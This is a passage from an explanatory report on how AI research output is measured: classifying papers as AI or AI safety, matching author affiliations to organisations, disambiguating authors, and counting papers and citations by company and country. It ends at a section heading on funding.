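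CSET then used weak supervision, which lets a model learn from more papers than people have labelled by hand. The team added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers and wrote 83 rules for guessing whether a paper was about safety. Most of the rules are based on particular words, venues or dates, and the rest use groups of similar papers. The team combined the rules to give every paper a rough label, then trained a simple statistical model on those labels.

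On the validation papers, which the team had set aside for testing, the model's precision was 73.1% and its recall was 79.8%. Suppose it flags 1,000 papers in the full corpus. About 731 of them really are about AI safety. Those 731 are 79.8% of all the safety papers, so the true total is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.731}{0.798} \approx 916$$

The list includes 269 papers that do not belong on it and omits about 185 that do. These errors partly cancel out, so the raw count is about 9% too high, but they could matter a lot for a company with only a handful of safety papers.

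The estimate of 916 holds only if the validation papers resemble the whole corpus, and they probably don't. ETO gathered its candidates partly from safety-relevant conferences and workshops, so safety papers were probably more common among them than among AI papers in general. If precision in the full corpus were 50%, with the same recall, the true total would be about 627. The validation set was also small, at 15% of the data, or about 420 hand-labelled papers if the team divided them evenly.

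### When the definition changes

Changing the definition of an AI paper can create or hide a trend in publication counts. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used CSET's data, covered papers in English and Chinese, and counted 242,290 AI publications for 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) switched to English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science, and began using the CSO Classifier. The program compares a paper's title and abstract with a map of about 15,000 computer science topics, looking for exact matches and words with related meanings.

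Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) kept that approach and counted about 258,000 publications for 2024, 6.3% more than for 2023, which implies about 242,600 for 2023. Joining the old series to the new one would make AI publishing appear flat between 2022 and 2023.

The two totals are close only by coincidence, because their contents are very different:

| | 2024 edition, for 2022 | 2026 edition, for 2024 |
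|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 232,670 | 124,000 |
| Conference papers | 41,170 | 62,030 |
| Industry's share | 7.9% | 11.5% |

If the figures from successive editions were joined into one series, journal output would appear to fall by almost half in two years, and industry's share would appear to grow by almost half. Stanford HAI changed the source, the languages and the classifier together, so readers cannot tell from the published figures how much each change contributed. In both the 2024 and 2025 editions, it said that the new figures differed "slightly" from the previous year's, which may be true of the totals but is badly misleading about the breakdown by publication type and sector.

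Even improving a classifier can abruptly change the number of papers counted as AI research. CSET's 2019 model had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%, so its count would be about 102% of the true number of AI papers. Its replacement had a precision of 89% and a recall of 87%, so its count would be about 98%. If the two tests were comparable, the upgrade alone would reduce the count by more than 4%.

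Publishers can avoid a visible jump by running the new method on every past year, but then figures from earlier editions no longer match the new ones. The best check is to count at least one year with both methods before interpreting a change.

### Who gains from a broad or narrow definition

The broader the definition of AI research, the more it favours organisations that apply AI over those that develop its methods. Liu and colleagues deliberately started with a narrow definition, removing 818 papers on applications from the set they used to find search terms and leaving out the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Stanford HAI's restriction to computer science can similarly exclude a hospital's study of AI for reading X-rays. A narrow definition makes sense for comparing OpenAI with DeepSeek, but not for working out which countries use AI most widely in their research.

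Some analysts count every paper from selected conferences instead of classifying papers individually. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, less than half the number Stanford HAI counts for 2024 alone. Of the five subfields it compares, web research and information retrieval was the most strongly led by industry. None of CSET's six arXiv tags covers that subfield, so a company whose researchers work mainly on search and recommendations will tend to have more of its papers counted by a conference list like this one than by CSET's labels.

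The choice of classification method can reverse how countries rank. In Schoeberl and colleagues' data, China has 44% of the AI papers found by keyword search and the United States has 13%. Among papers from the 13 leading conferences, the United States has 45% and China has 25%. Part of that reversal comes from how selective the conferences are rather than from a difference in what counts as AI.

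## How an affiliation is matched to an organisation

Once analysts have decided which papers are about AI, they need to know who employed the authors. Authors write their affiliations however they like, and publishers' systems garble some of them. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports almost 200,000 different strings for the University of British Columbia, including "UBC" and "University of Brtish Columbia".

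A list of known spellings would not be enough. Duran-Silva, Accuosto and colleagues (2024), in *AffilGood*, found more than eight million different affiliation strings in OpenAlex's papers from 2023, and 72% of them had not appeared in the previous five years. They estimate that 23% of affiliations are not in English.

### From text to identifier

Duran-Silva and colleagues give this example of a difficult affiliation: "Deanery of Biomedical Sciences, University of Edinburgh, and TW2Informatics Ltd, Gothenburg, 42166, Sweden". It lists a department, a university and a company, but gives a country only for the company. Most systems extract such a string, split it into parts, retrieve candidate organisations from ROR, score them, and assign one or more identifiers, in roughly that order.

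Extraction is necessary because text taken from a PDF often includes email addresses, acknowledgements or scraps of the paper itself. One string in the AffilGood data ends with "ENaC, epithelial sodium channel", and a program could take ENaC for the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile, a French aviation school. The software also has to find where one affiliation stops and another starts. Splitting the text at semicolons scored 79% in Duran-Silva's test, and a language model trained for the task scored 94%. These are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ and are high only when both are high:

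$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Another language model then labels each part of the affiliation with a type, such as organisation, sub-organisation, city or country. AffilGood attaches a sub-organisation to the next organisation on its right. In the example, it would correctly treat the Deanery as part of the University of Edinburgh.

Comparing every string closely with more than 125,000 ROR records would be slow, so the software first retrieves a few candidates. AffilGood uses a search engine that holds each organisation's names from ROR, plus translations from Wikidata. S2AFF, the system behind Semantic Scholar, looks for records that share many words and letter sequences with the string. AffRo, which Kallipoliti, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) present in *From raw affiliations to organization identifiers*, considers only organisations in countries named in the string. This usually removes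 many bad candidates, but in the example it would limit the search for the University of Edinburgh to organisations in Sweden.

Each candidate then gets a score. AffRo uses cosine similarity, which treats two names as lists of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

If the numbers are word counts, "Optical Sciences" and "Optical Sciences Center" share two words, and their similarity is $2/(\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.82. AffRo's most balanced setting requires 0.827 for organisations other than universities, so it would narrowly reject this match. The setting with the best recall requires only 0.662 and would accept it. A lower threshold finds more of the true matches but also accepts more false ones.

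Systems also differ in how many identifiers they assign. S2AFF picks the best candidate for the whole string if it scores at least 0.20, so in the example the paper would be credited to the university or the company, but not both. AffilGood and AffRo can assign several identifiers to one string. AffilGood accepts the top candidate if it scores at least three times as high as the second. Otherwise, it passes up to five candidates to a small generative language model, which chooses among them. All three can also return no identifier, which is correct when an organisation has no ROR record.

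OpenAlex's original models treated every institution as a possible label and predicted the labels directly from the whole string, without separate steps for splitting and retrieval. OpenAlex trained them on old affiliations from Microsoft Academic Graph and on artificial strings assembled from names, acronyms, cities and countries. Justin Barrett, the engineer responsible, told ROR (2023) that the artificial strings made the model much more robust.

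OpenAlex has since added a second method, which ROR and Crossref developed together (ROR, *Faster Affiliation Matching at Scale*, 2025). ROR made the same method the default in its own lookup service in May 2026, and reports that it has better precision and recall than the method it replaced (ROR, *Default affiliation matching strategy is now single search*, 2026).

### How accurate the matching is

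To compare systems, Kallipoliti and colleagues had experts assign ROR identifiers by hand to 1,374 affiliation strings from Crossref. At least two experts judged each string. The team also used a larger set of strings for which publishers had supplied the identifiers.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on publishers' strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffRo, balanced setting | 96.5% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
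| S2AFF | 96.4% | 84.6% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| OpenAlex's original models | 91.4% | 92.9% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

AffRo's lead is less impressive than it looks. The team appears to have chosen its settings on the same 1,374 strings it used for the test. On the publishers' strings, AffRo beat OpenAlex by only 1.5 percentage points, and those strings were fairly easy, since the comparison covered only the 30,740 for which every system returned exactly one answer.

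A bigger limitation, at least for anyone studying companies, is that the experts dropped strings they could not confidently assign an identifier to, so every string left in the test has a right answer in ROR. In real data, some employers have no ROR record. A system that tends to return a match anyway will be wrong in those cases, but this test does not penalise that tendency.

Duran-Silva and colleagues used harder affiliation strings. The figures below are F1 scores on four sets: strings in 20 languages other than English, complicated French strings that name about three organisations each, strings that name several unrelated organisations, and a mixed set from many countries.

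| System | 20 languages | French | Unrelated organisations | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffilGood, multilingual version | 71.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| OpenAlex's original models | 39.4% | 11.8% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| S2AFF | 54.6% | 36.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| AffRo, earlier version | 45.2% | 40.8% | 55.8% | 72.6% |

OpenAlex's models came first on the mixed set and last on the French one, so readers need to know which strings an accuracy figure covers to interpret it. The mixed set is probably the best guide to accuracy for large AI companies, whose researchers tend to write short affiliations in English. OpenAlex's score on that set may still be too high, because earlier versions of the set were public and could have been in a system's training data.

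OpenAlex says its precision is above 98% and its recall above 90% for most academic institutions. These figures are higher than those from either test, but both tests used its original models, and OpenAlex has changed its matching at least twice since. The École des Ponts was an exception in the 2024 check, with a precision of 76%.

### Why small companies fare worse

The figures above are for academic institutions, and OpenAlex warns that errors can be especially severe for companies and small institutes. The matching model has few papers from a small company to learn from, and the company's name is often short and made of ordinary words. Some AI companies, such as Cohere and Mistral, have names like this.

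Size makes the problem worse even if the software is equally good at recognising every organisation. Suppose an organisation has $N$ papers, the software finds a share $r$ of them, and it also wrongly assigns $F$ papers that belong to others. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rN}{rN + F}$$

Two hypothetical organisations each have a recall of 90% and 100 wrongly matched papers. The first, a start-up with 200 papers, is matched to 180 of them plus the 100 wrong ones, so its precision is 180/280, or 64%. The second, a university with 100,000 papers, is matched to 90,000 of them plus 100 wrong ones, so its precision is 99.9%. Their pooled precision is 99.8%, which would look excellent in a report on the whole database.

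The database would show 280 papers for the start-up, 40% too many, and 90,100 for the university, about 10% too few. The university would appear to have about 322 times as many papers as the start-up, when it really has 500 times as many.

The example assumes that the number of strays does not depend on an organisation's size. This simplification is reasonable because strays come mainly from the wording of a name. In March 2026, Jeppsson reported in *Example of affiliation anomaly (Oldham council)* that OpenAlex was linking many unrelated strings, some beginning with "Independent", to Oldham Council, an English local authority. A local authority publishes so little that even a modest number of strays could outnumber its own papers.

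### Where matches go wrong

The most basic failure is having no affiliation text to match. This happened when OpenAlex lost affiliations in its move to Walden, and it can also happen when software looks for an affiliation in the wrong place. Érudit, a Canadian platform for journals in the social sciences and humanities, puts a standard cover page on its articles, but OpenAlex's software seems to look for affiliations in the footnotes of the first page. Simon van Bellen of Érudit reported checking OpenAlex's results against the platform's own records, in a discussion McCurley (2025) started called *bad data quality for affiliations*. OpenAlex had every affiliation right for 61% of author–article pairs, at least one right and one wrong for 13%, and none right for 26%.

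Érudit's layout is unusual, so these rates are probably worse than average. Another user in the same discussion, Euan Adie, had compared OpenAlex with hand-checked data and found correct affiliations for about 80% of articles. Most of the rest lacked data, but some affiliations are wrong, even for leading companies. McCurley's own entry listed the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, where McCurley had no connection, when the correct affiliation was apparently Google.

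Name collisions often happen because the true employer is missing from ROR. For example, ROR has a record for a company called "Optical Sciences" but none for the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona, so OpenAlex credited some of the centre's papers to the company. The affiliation on one such paper begins with exactly the words "Optical Sciences", so a stricter similarity threshold would not help. The software has to give more weight to "University of Arizona" later in the string. OpenAlex found thousands of similar errors when it audited organisations on government watch lists.

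Few departments have their own ROR records. Kallipoliti and colleagues put university departments at about 0.06% of ROR, which would be fewer than a hundred records. In their hand-checked data, about three-quarters of the correct identifiers belonged to a parent organisation rather than the most specific unit the author named. An analyst usually wants the parent organisation for a university, but for a company it depends on whether the analyst is comparing companies or laboratories.

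#### Parents and subsidiaries

ROR links organisations in several ways, including as parent, child or "related". When a user looks up an organisation, OpenAlex includes its children's papers in the total but not those of organisations that are only "related". *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) shows how these links can affect a university's total. The German biodiversity centre iDiv is "related" to its partner universities, so OpenAlex counts it separately, while Scopus can include its papers in a university's total. The quantum-physics cluster ct.qmat is linked to both the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Dresden, so a paper from Dresden can count towards Würzburg's total even if nobody in Würzburg worked on it.

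The same choice matters for AI companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, rank companies by the number of papers they published with universities at two leading AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Microsoft Research Asia comes first with 612, Alibaba second with 544, and the rest of Microsoft third with 407. If no paper involved both parts of Microsoft, the company as a whole had 1,019, nearly twice Alibaba's total. The split also affects the comparison of countries. Yamauchi and Katsurai treat Microsoft Research Asia as Chinese because it is based in China, and so count six Chinese institutions and four American ones in the top ten.

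Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the software may apply them inconsistently. AffRo assigns "Google" alone to the parent company's record, but may assign a more specific name to a subsidiary's. A laboratory's count therefore depends partly on how fully its researchers write their affiliations. Duran-Silva and colleagues treat giving a subsidiary its parent's identifier as an error, which is right for comparing laboratories. The error doesn't affect comparisons of whole companies if the analyst adds the subsidiaries' counts to the parent's.

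#### New names and second employers

Organisations also change their names. ROR can mark a record as inactive and point to its successor, and AffRo follows that pointer. A database that does not follow it puts older and newer papers under different identifiers. Lovakov and Sterligov found 159 papers from the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology in Scopus and none in OpenAlex. They do not identify the cause, but a mix-up between old and new records is likely because the institute had a different name until 2022. An AI laboratory that merges or changes its name could disappear from a chart in the same way while its researchers keep publishing.

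An author with two employers may list them in separate strings or in one, as in the Edinburgh example. S2AFF assigns only one organisation to each string, so it always misses an employer when both are in the same string. This matters for AI because many researchers hold posts at a university and a company at the same time. If the software keeps only the university, a joint university-company paper is counted as purely academic.

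### OpenAlex against Scopus

The tests of matching software use affiliation strings that someone has already extracted. Lovakov and Sterligov measured the final result, the number of papers that OpenAlex and Scopus each credit to an institution. They began with 2,032 journals in the top tier of Norway's official list and kept 639 for which the two databases had nearly the same number of publications from 2020 to 2025. Because these totals were so close, most of any gap between an institution's two counts should come from affiliations. In October 2026 they counted the papers of 200 German institutions in both databases.

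OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus. About two-thirds of the institutions had more papers in Scopus, and 28% had more in OpenAlex. The median gap was ten papers, but a few large gaps raised the average to 79.

The rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.993 (1 means identical order). This is reassuring for broad comparisons, but the correlation is high largely because the 200 institutions differ so much in size, from fewer than 20 papers to several thousand. Institutions of similar size could still rank in a different order depending on the database. Among the universities of Jena, Leipzig, Kiel and Düsseldorf, Jena comes first in Scopus with 3,322 papers and last in OpenAlex with 2,226. The order of a few AI companies with similar paper counts could also depend on the database used.

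The gap varied a lot by field and publisher, reaching 36% in haematology and 26% for journals of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. OpenAlex had slightly more links than Scopus for the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science, which is a good sign for AI. But Lovakov and Sterligov's selection rule excluded one of the field's main journals, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, because the totals were too far apart, with 91 publications in OpenAlex and 2,022 in Scopus. Many of the missing papers are probably in OpenAlex under another source, such as arXiv, but a search by journal would not find them.

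To see why the counts differed, the two researchers examined 67 institution-journal pairs with especially large gaps. These contained 4,645 links that only Scopus had. In 34% of them, OpenAlex listed what was probably the same author but without the affiliation. In 23%, it had no affiliation text for any author of the paper. Another 10% arose because the two databases differed in what they counted as part of an institution. OpenAlex had the institution's name in the author's affiliation text but failed to assign the institution in only two cases.

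So for these universities and institutes, the matching step that the benchmarks measure caused almost none of the loss. Most of it happened earlier, when OpenAlex failed to obtain the text or attached the wrong text to an author. Matching may cause more of the loss for companies, which are more likely to share a name with another organisation, but the sample contains hardly any companies to test this on. One is Roche's German holding company, with 40 papers in OpenAlex and 47 in Scopus.

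Scopus was not always right either. For one physics paper, OpenAlex placed an author in Minsk when the published article listed Antwerp. Scopus had Antwerp, but added a German laboratory that the article did not list. OpenAlex also had 1,645 links in the same sample that Scopus lacked. About 35% of those came from papers that the databases assigned to different years or journals, and Lovakov and Sterligov could not explain another 37%. The 6.8% measures disagreement between the databases, so OpenAlex's true error rate could be higher or lower.

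These results describe OpenAlex after a major update to its matching software in August and September 2026. Before the update, the gap had been widening, with a marked drop in linked papers for 2024. Afterwards, recent years had about the same share of links as earlier ones. OpenAlex tells anyone who keeps a copy of its data to reload it in full, and Lovakov and Sterligov advise redoing analyses that used older copies. Their advice applies to most published rankings of AI developers that rely on OpenAlex, because those rankings use data taken before the update.

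OpenAlex has also partly fixed the problem with very long author lists. A search by institution now covers every author, although each result still shows only the first 100 authors.

### Telling authors apart

Databases also group papers by author, and they sometimes split one person's papers among several profiles or merge several people into one. These mistakes don't directly change a company's paper count, because the employer is taken from the affiliation on each paper, but they can distort counts of a company's researchers and records of their moves between laboratories. Affiliation errors can also cause profile errors, since OpenAlex uses the matched institution to help identify the author.

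Common Chinese names are especially difficult to match, because different names often look the same in the Latin alphabet. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) found the name "Zhang, Zhiguo" in OpenAlex with three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belong to three people. The study covered 900 scholars from each of China, the United States and Europe who had published in leading journals. OpenAlex had split 87 of the Chinese scholars and 54 of the Americans among several profiles. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, had split 147 of the Chinese scholars and 104 of the Americans.

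The evidence on merged profiles is less consistent. Forty of Clarivate's identifiers each covered more than one of the Chinese scholars, and only five covered more than one of the Americans, as one would expect. But 171 covered more than one of the Europeans, which Zhao and Chen do not explain. They also used language-model agents to build the reference lists, so some of the apparent errors may be in the lists.

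*What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, October 2026) made a much larger comparison. It checked author profiles in OpenAlex and the commercial database Dimensions against the records of 30 research institutions. Those records confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to the institutions' researchers and 69.6% of those that Dimensions did. OpenAlex had split 35.1% of the researchers among several profiles, and Dimensions had split 19.6%.

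Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions. The test may favour Dimensions because some institutions had used it to help compile the records, whereas OpenAlex is not among the documented sources. An unconfirmed paper is not necessarily wrong, because the institution may have failed to record it.

Porter also counted the profiles that list more than 40 institutions, a test that does not depend on those records. Few people work at that many institutions in a career, so such a profile has almost certainly merged several people. OpenAlex had 137,947 of these profiles and Dimensions had 4,166. Porter expects merged profiles to cluster by country, because they are most frequent for common names. Errors that cluster this way don't cancel out in a national total. Porter did not test this for China, since 28 of the 30 institutions in the study are in mainly English-speaking research systems.

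OpenAlex said in its plans for 2026 that it would completely rewrite its author matching. Porter's figures come from the 14 October release, so an analyst using a later release should at least repeat the count of profiles with more than 40 institutions, which needs no outside data.

### Remedies and their limits

Institutions that pay for OpenAlex membership can link an affiliation string to their ROR record or remove a wrong link, which helps with odd spellings and name collisions. But OpenAlex does not let an institution claim a paper unless the affiliation text includes the institution's name, so members cannot fix the most common failures in Lovakov and Sterligov's sample, where the name was missing.

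Another remedy is to read the missing text from the PDF, as COMET did for nearly all of arXiv. Yamauchi and Katsurai did this for 20,549 AAAI and IJCAI papers because the databases they considered lacked many of those papers or their affiliations. They used GROBID, a free program, to extract titles, authors and affiliations, then S2AFF to match the affiliations to ROR. S2AFF matched 22,408 (88%) of the 25,581 different affiliation strings with enough confidence, and the other 3,173 needed separate treatment.

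The two researchers wanted to know whether each organisation was a company. ROR gives the type of every organisation it lists. For the unmatched strings, they used a keyword list, a web search and a trained classifier, and accepted the answer if all three agreed. Four people checked the remaining 1,842 organisations by hand, which took about 35 hours, or a little over a minute per organisation. Checking by hand is manageable for two conferences but not for all of OpenAlex.

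Yamauchi and Katsurai acknowledge that GROBID sometimes omits affiliations or gets them wrong when it reads PDFs. PDFs also help only if the database uses them well. OpenAlex already runs GROBID on open-access papers, yet Lovakov and Sterligov found a slightly larger gap for open-access journals, 8.1%, than for their sample as a whole.

An email address can also help identify an author's employer. An address ending in google.com suggests that the author works at Google, even if the affiliation is unreadable. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted arXiv's AI papers from 2021 to 2025 into academic, industry and mixed. A language model first read the names and affiliations. If it found no clear institution, it also looked at the email domains. Endings such as .edu, .ac and .gov counted as academic, and .com, .ai and .io as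 industry.

On a sample of 100 papers, the extra step raised the accuracy of the chosen model, GPT-4o-mini, from 87% to 93%. The difference is six papers, so the true gain could be noticeably larger or smaller. The domain rules are also crude. They count government laboratories as academic, and a student who gives a Gmail address could be mistaken for a company employee unless the model recognises the domain as a public email service.

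Coverage is the greater weakness. The method left 16,462 of the 44,832 papers from 2025 unclassified, or 37%. Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 of the unclassified papers and found that 62% were academic, 30% mixed and 8% purely industrial. Among the classified papers, 35.4% had at least one industry author. Adding the unclassified papers in the proportions found in the sample gives 36.3%, with a margin of about five points because the sample was so small. Leaving them out would therefore have made little difference to industry's share in 2025.

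To rank individual companies, the analyst would need more than these three categories. They would have to link each domain to its owner, update the list as companies merge, and decide whether a deepmind.com address counts for DeepMind or Google.

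## How papers and citations are credited and compared

Many AI papers have authors from several organisations or countries. Even when a database has matched every author to the right employer, analysts must still decide how to divide credit for the paper and its citations.

### Full and fractional counting

Full counting gives every organisation or country on a paper credit for the whole paper. Fractional counting divides one unit of credit among them, usually in proportion to their authors. If paper $i$ has $a_i$ authors, of whom $a_{ik}$ work for organisation or country $k$, the two counts are

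$$\text{full}_k = \text{number of papers with } a_{ik} > 0, \qquad \text{fractional}_k = \sum_i \frac{a_{ik}}{a_i}$$

OECD.AI, which offers both counts, gives the example of a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France:

| Method | United States | China | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
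| Fractional, by country | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The same rule applies to citations. If the paper has 60 citations, full counting credits each country with 60. Fractional counting by author gives the United States 40 and the other two countries 10 each.

The word "fractional" does not fully describe a counting method, as the last two rows show. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, describe four versions, which divide credit equally among a paper's authors, addresses, organisations or countries. They prefer to count authors or addresses. If nine of a paper's ten authors work at one university and the tenth works elsewhere, counting by organisation gives the university half the credit, though it probably contributed more. Their preference is sensible as a general rule, but it can undervalue a company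 that supplies the computing power for an experiment and only one of the authors.

Dividing credit equally among the organisations on a paper requires standardised names for all of them, including those the analyst is not studying. Suppose a paper has authors from Google, DeepMind and Stanford. Stanford gets a third of the credit if the database lists DeepMind separately, and half if it treats DeepMind as part of Google. Counting by author avoids this problem because Stanford's share of the authors is the same either way.

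Researchers with two employers are hard to credit under any method. Waltman and van Eck split the researcher's credit between the employers, but Hung warns that OpenAlex may not record joint posts consistently, so the split can vary from paper to paper.

The choice between full and fractional counting matters most for organisations that collaborate a lot. Suppose one company writes 100 papers alone, while a second writes 40 alone and supplies one of the six authors on each of another 120. The second company leads by 160 to 100 under full counting, but trails by 40 under fractional counting, which credits it with 40 + 120/6 = 60 papers. Full counting shows how many papers a company took part in, while fractional counting estimates how much of the work it did. An analyst who reports only one should at least state which.

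### What citation measures reward

The simplest citation measure is the total number of citations to an organisation's papers. Larger and older organisations tend to have higher totals, and one famous paper can account for most of the citations. Suppose two laboratories each published ten papers in the same year. The first has one paper with 5,000 citations and nine with 10 each, for a total of 5,090. The second has 200 citations for every paper, for a total of 2,000. The first looks more than twice as influential, though most of its papers received few citations.

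#### Adjusting for age and field

A fixed window removes most of the advantage of older papers by counting citations only for a set period after publication. Waltman and van Eck use four calendar years, including the year of publication, so for a 2010 paper they count citations until the end of 2013. The drawback is that results come late. At the end of 2026, the newest papers with a complete window are those from 2023. A shorter window gives earlier results but favours work that people notice quickly.

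OECD.AI instead divides a paper's citations by its age, which assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate. However, in a study of leading AI conferences, discussed below, citations most often went to papers published two years earlier and declined sharply for older ones. Very new papers and old papers past their citation peak will therefore tend to score too low.

Citation totals also depend on field size. Stanford HAI counts about 118,000 AI publications on computer vision in 2024 and only 5,000 on robotics. A successful vision paper therefore has many more potential citers, so raw totals will tend to favour a vision laboratory over an equally good robotics laboratory.

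Percentiles account for both age and field by ranking each paper only against others from the same field and year. Analysts often report the share of an organisation's papers that reach the top 10%. If the threshold for the two imaginary laboratories were 100 citations, the first would have 10% of its papers in the top 10% and the second would have 100%. The measure favours consistency but doesn't reflect how far a paper exceeds the threshold. It can also make an organisation that publishes only a few carefully chosen papers look stronger than it is, so analysts should report the number of papers alongside it.

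Another adjustment divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so that 1 means average. Waltman and van Eck show that this works properly only with fractional counting. In their example, the whole world consists of four papers and two countries, A and B:

| Paper | Country | Citations | Citations divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 6 | 1.2 |
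| 3 | B | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | A and B | 10 | 2.0 |

Full counting gives A an average of 1.27 and B an average of 1.10, so both countries are above the world average, which is absurd. With half of paper 4 credited to each country, A scores 1.12 and B scores 0.80. They call the excess the "full counting bonus". If $c_i$ is the citation score of paper $i$, $m_i$ the number of countries on it and $n$ the number of papers, the bonus is

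$$\frac{\sum_i m_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} - \frac{\sum_i c_i}{n}$$

Here the bonus is 6/5 − 4/4 = 0.20. It is positive whenever papers from several countries attract more citations than papers from one. Waltman and van Eck found that they generally do, using journal articles from 2009 and 2010 across all the sciences. Full counting therefore tends to raise both the paper counts and the citation scores of organisations with many international partners.

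#### Citations per author

Dividing a paper's citations by its number of authors keeps large teams from ranking higher just because of their size. A paper with 400 citations and four authors scores 100, while one with 2,000 citations and 400 authors scores 5. This favours small teams and lowers the score of a developer that lists everyone who worked on a large model. Some analysts divide by the number of researchers at an organisation instead, but the result depends on correct author profiles and on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI would score low per employee because so few of its staff publish regularly.

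#### Self-citation and national habits

An organisation can also raise its citation total by citing its own papers. Removing those citations requires knowing where both the citing and the cited authors work, so errors in either set of affiliations affect the result.

Citing colleagues in one's own country causes a less obvious distortion. If researchers everywhere do this equally and every country's share of papers stays constant, the effect cancels out. It does not cancel out when one country is growing faster than the others. Let $p$ be a country's share of older papers and $q$ its share of the newer papers that cite them. Suppose authors reserve a proportion $h$ of their references for their own country and spread the rest in line with the papers available. The country's share of citations is then

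$$hq + (1-h)p = p + h(q-p)$$

By Hung's figures, China wrote 20.6% of AI papers in 2020 and 35.9% in 2025. If $h$ were 30%, 25.2% of the citations from 2025 papers to 2020 papers would go to China, about 22% more than its share of the 2020 papers. The United States, whose share was falling, would get about 10% less than its share. The 30% is a made-up value, but any positive $h$ would shift the results in the same directions. Part of a country's apparent rise in influence can therefore come from its growing share of papers alone.

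### How national shares have changed since 2000

Hung used OECD.AI's fractional counts to follow 11 countries and the European Union from 2000 to 2025. "China" means mainland China, and the EU figures leave out the United Kingdom even for the years when it was a member.

| Share of AI papers | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
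| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| European Union | 29.5% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| India | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The United States and the EU's combined share of the world's AI papers fell from 57% to 24%. The number of papers they published may still have grown, because a country loses share whenever its output grows more slowly than the world total.

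China's share peaked in 2009, fell until 2016 and then rose to its highest level yet. Hung does not establish why it fell. Chinese researchers may have lost ground, or a change in the database's coverage may have caused the dip. The drop of almost 12 percentage points between 2010 and 2015 is large enough to check in another database before trying to explain it.

To explain the American decline, Hung suggests that some research may have moved from universities to companies whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. This is plausible, but Hung does not test it. The study also has the same weaknesses as OECD.AI's data, including many papers with no known affiliation and a narrow definition of AI. The 2025 figures are provisional.

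#### Why the AI Index gives different shares

Hung and Stanford HAI both use OpenAlex, but for 2024 Hung puts China's share of papers at 33.1% and Stanford HAI puts it at 17.8%. Most of the gap comes from papers with no known country, which Stanford HAI counts in its total as "unknown" but OECD.AI leaves out of its country shares. Without these papers, Stanford HAI's figures become 29.2% for China and 12.0% for the United States, compared with Hung's 33.1% and about 11.2%.

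Several other differences could explain what remains. Stanford HAI uses full counting and its own classifier, and covers only English-language work in computer science. Hung relies on two OpenAlex subject labels in any field. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each difference contributes. Full counting probably narrows China's lead, though, because a paper with authors in both countries adds one to each total, which brings the ratio between them closer to one.

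A third set of figures fits this pattern. On a personal data dashboard, Poleg uses full counting for OpenAlex articles whose main topic is AI, and finds that China's share in 2025 was roughly twice that of the United States. In Hung's fractional data, China's share was three times that of the United States. Poleg and Hung also define AI differently, so the counting rule may not fully explain the gap between their results.

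#### The 100 most-cited papers

Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year. It takes the top 150 from OpenAlex, consults Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and cuts the list to 100 by hand. Every country represented on a paper gets full credit. The last column below adds up the credits of the ten countries and territories in the published chart.

| Year of papers | United States | China | Credits for all ten |
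|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 144 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 128 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 119 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 155 |

China's number rose from 33 to 41, which Stanford HAI lists among the chapter's main findings. Almost all of the rise came in 2024, when the total for the ten also jumped from 119 to 155. The most-cited papers of 2024 evidently had more international co-authorship than those of 2023. China's share of the ten's credits fell that year from 29% to 26%, though it was still higher than in 2021. Fractional counting might therefore show a smaller increase for China between 2023 and 2024, or none. The American decline since 2021 is much harder to explain this way, because the United States lost papers even as the total rose.

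The 2024 list is also the most likely to change, because its papers have had the least time to gather citations. Stanford HAI assigns each organisation to the country of its headquarters. Under this rule, a paper from Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing counts as American, whereas Yamauchi and Katsurai count the laboratory as Chinese. Hong Kong appears separately, with 15 papers in 2024.

### Tracing companies through their funding

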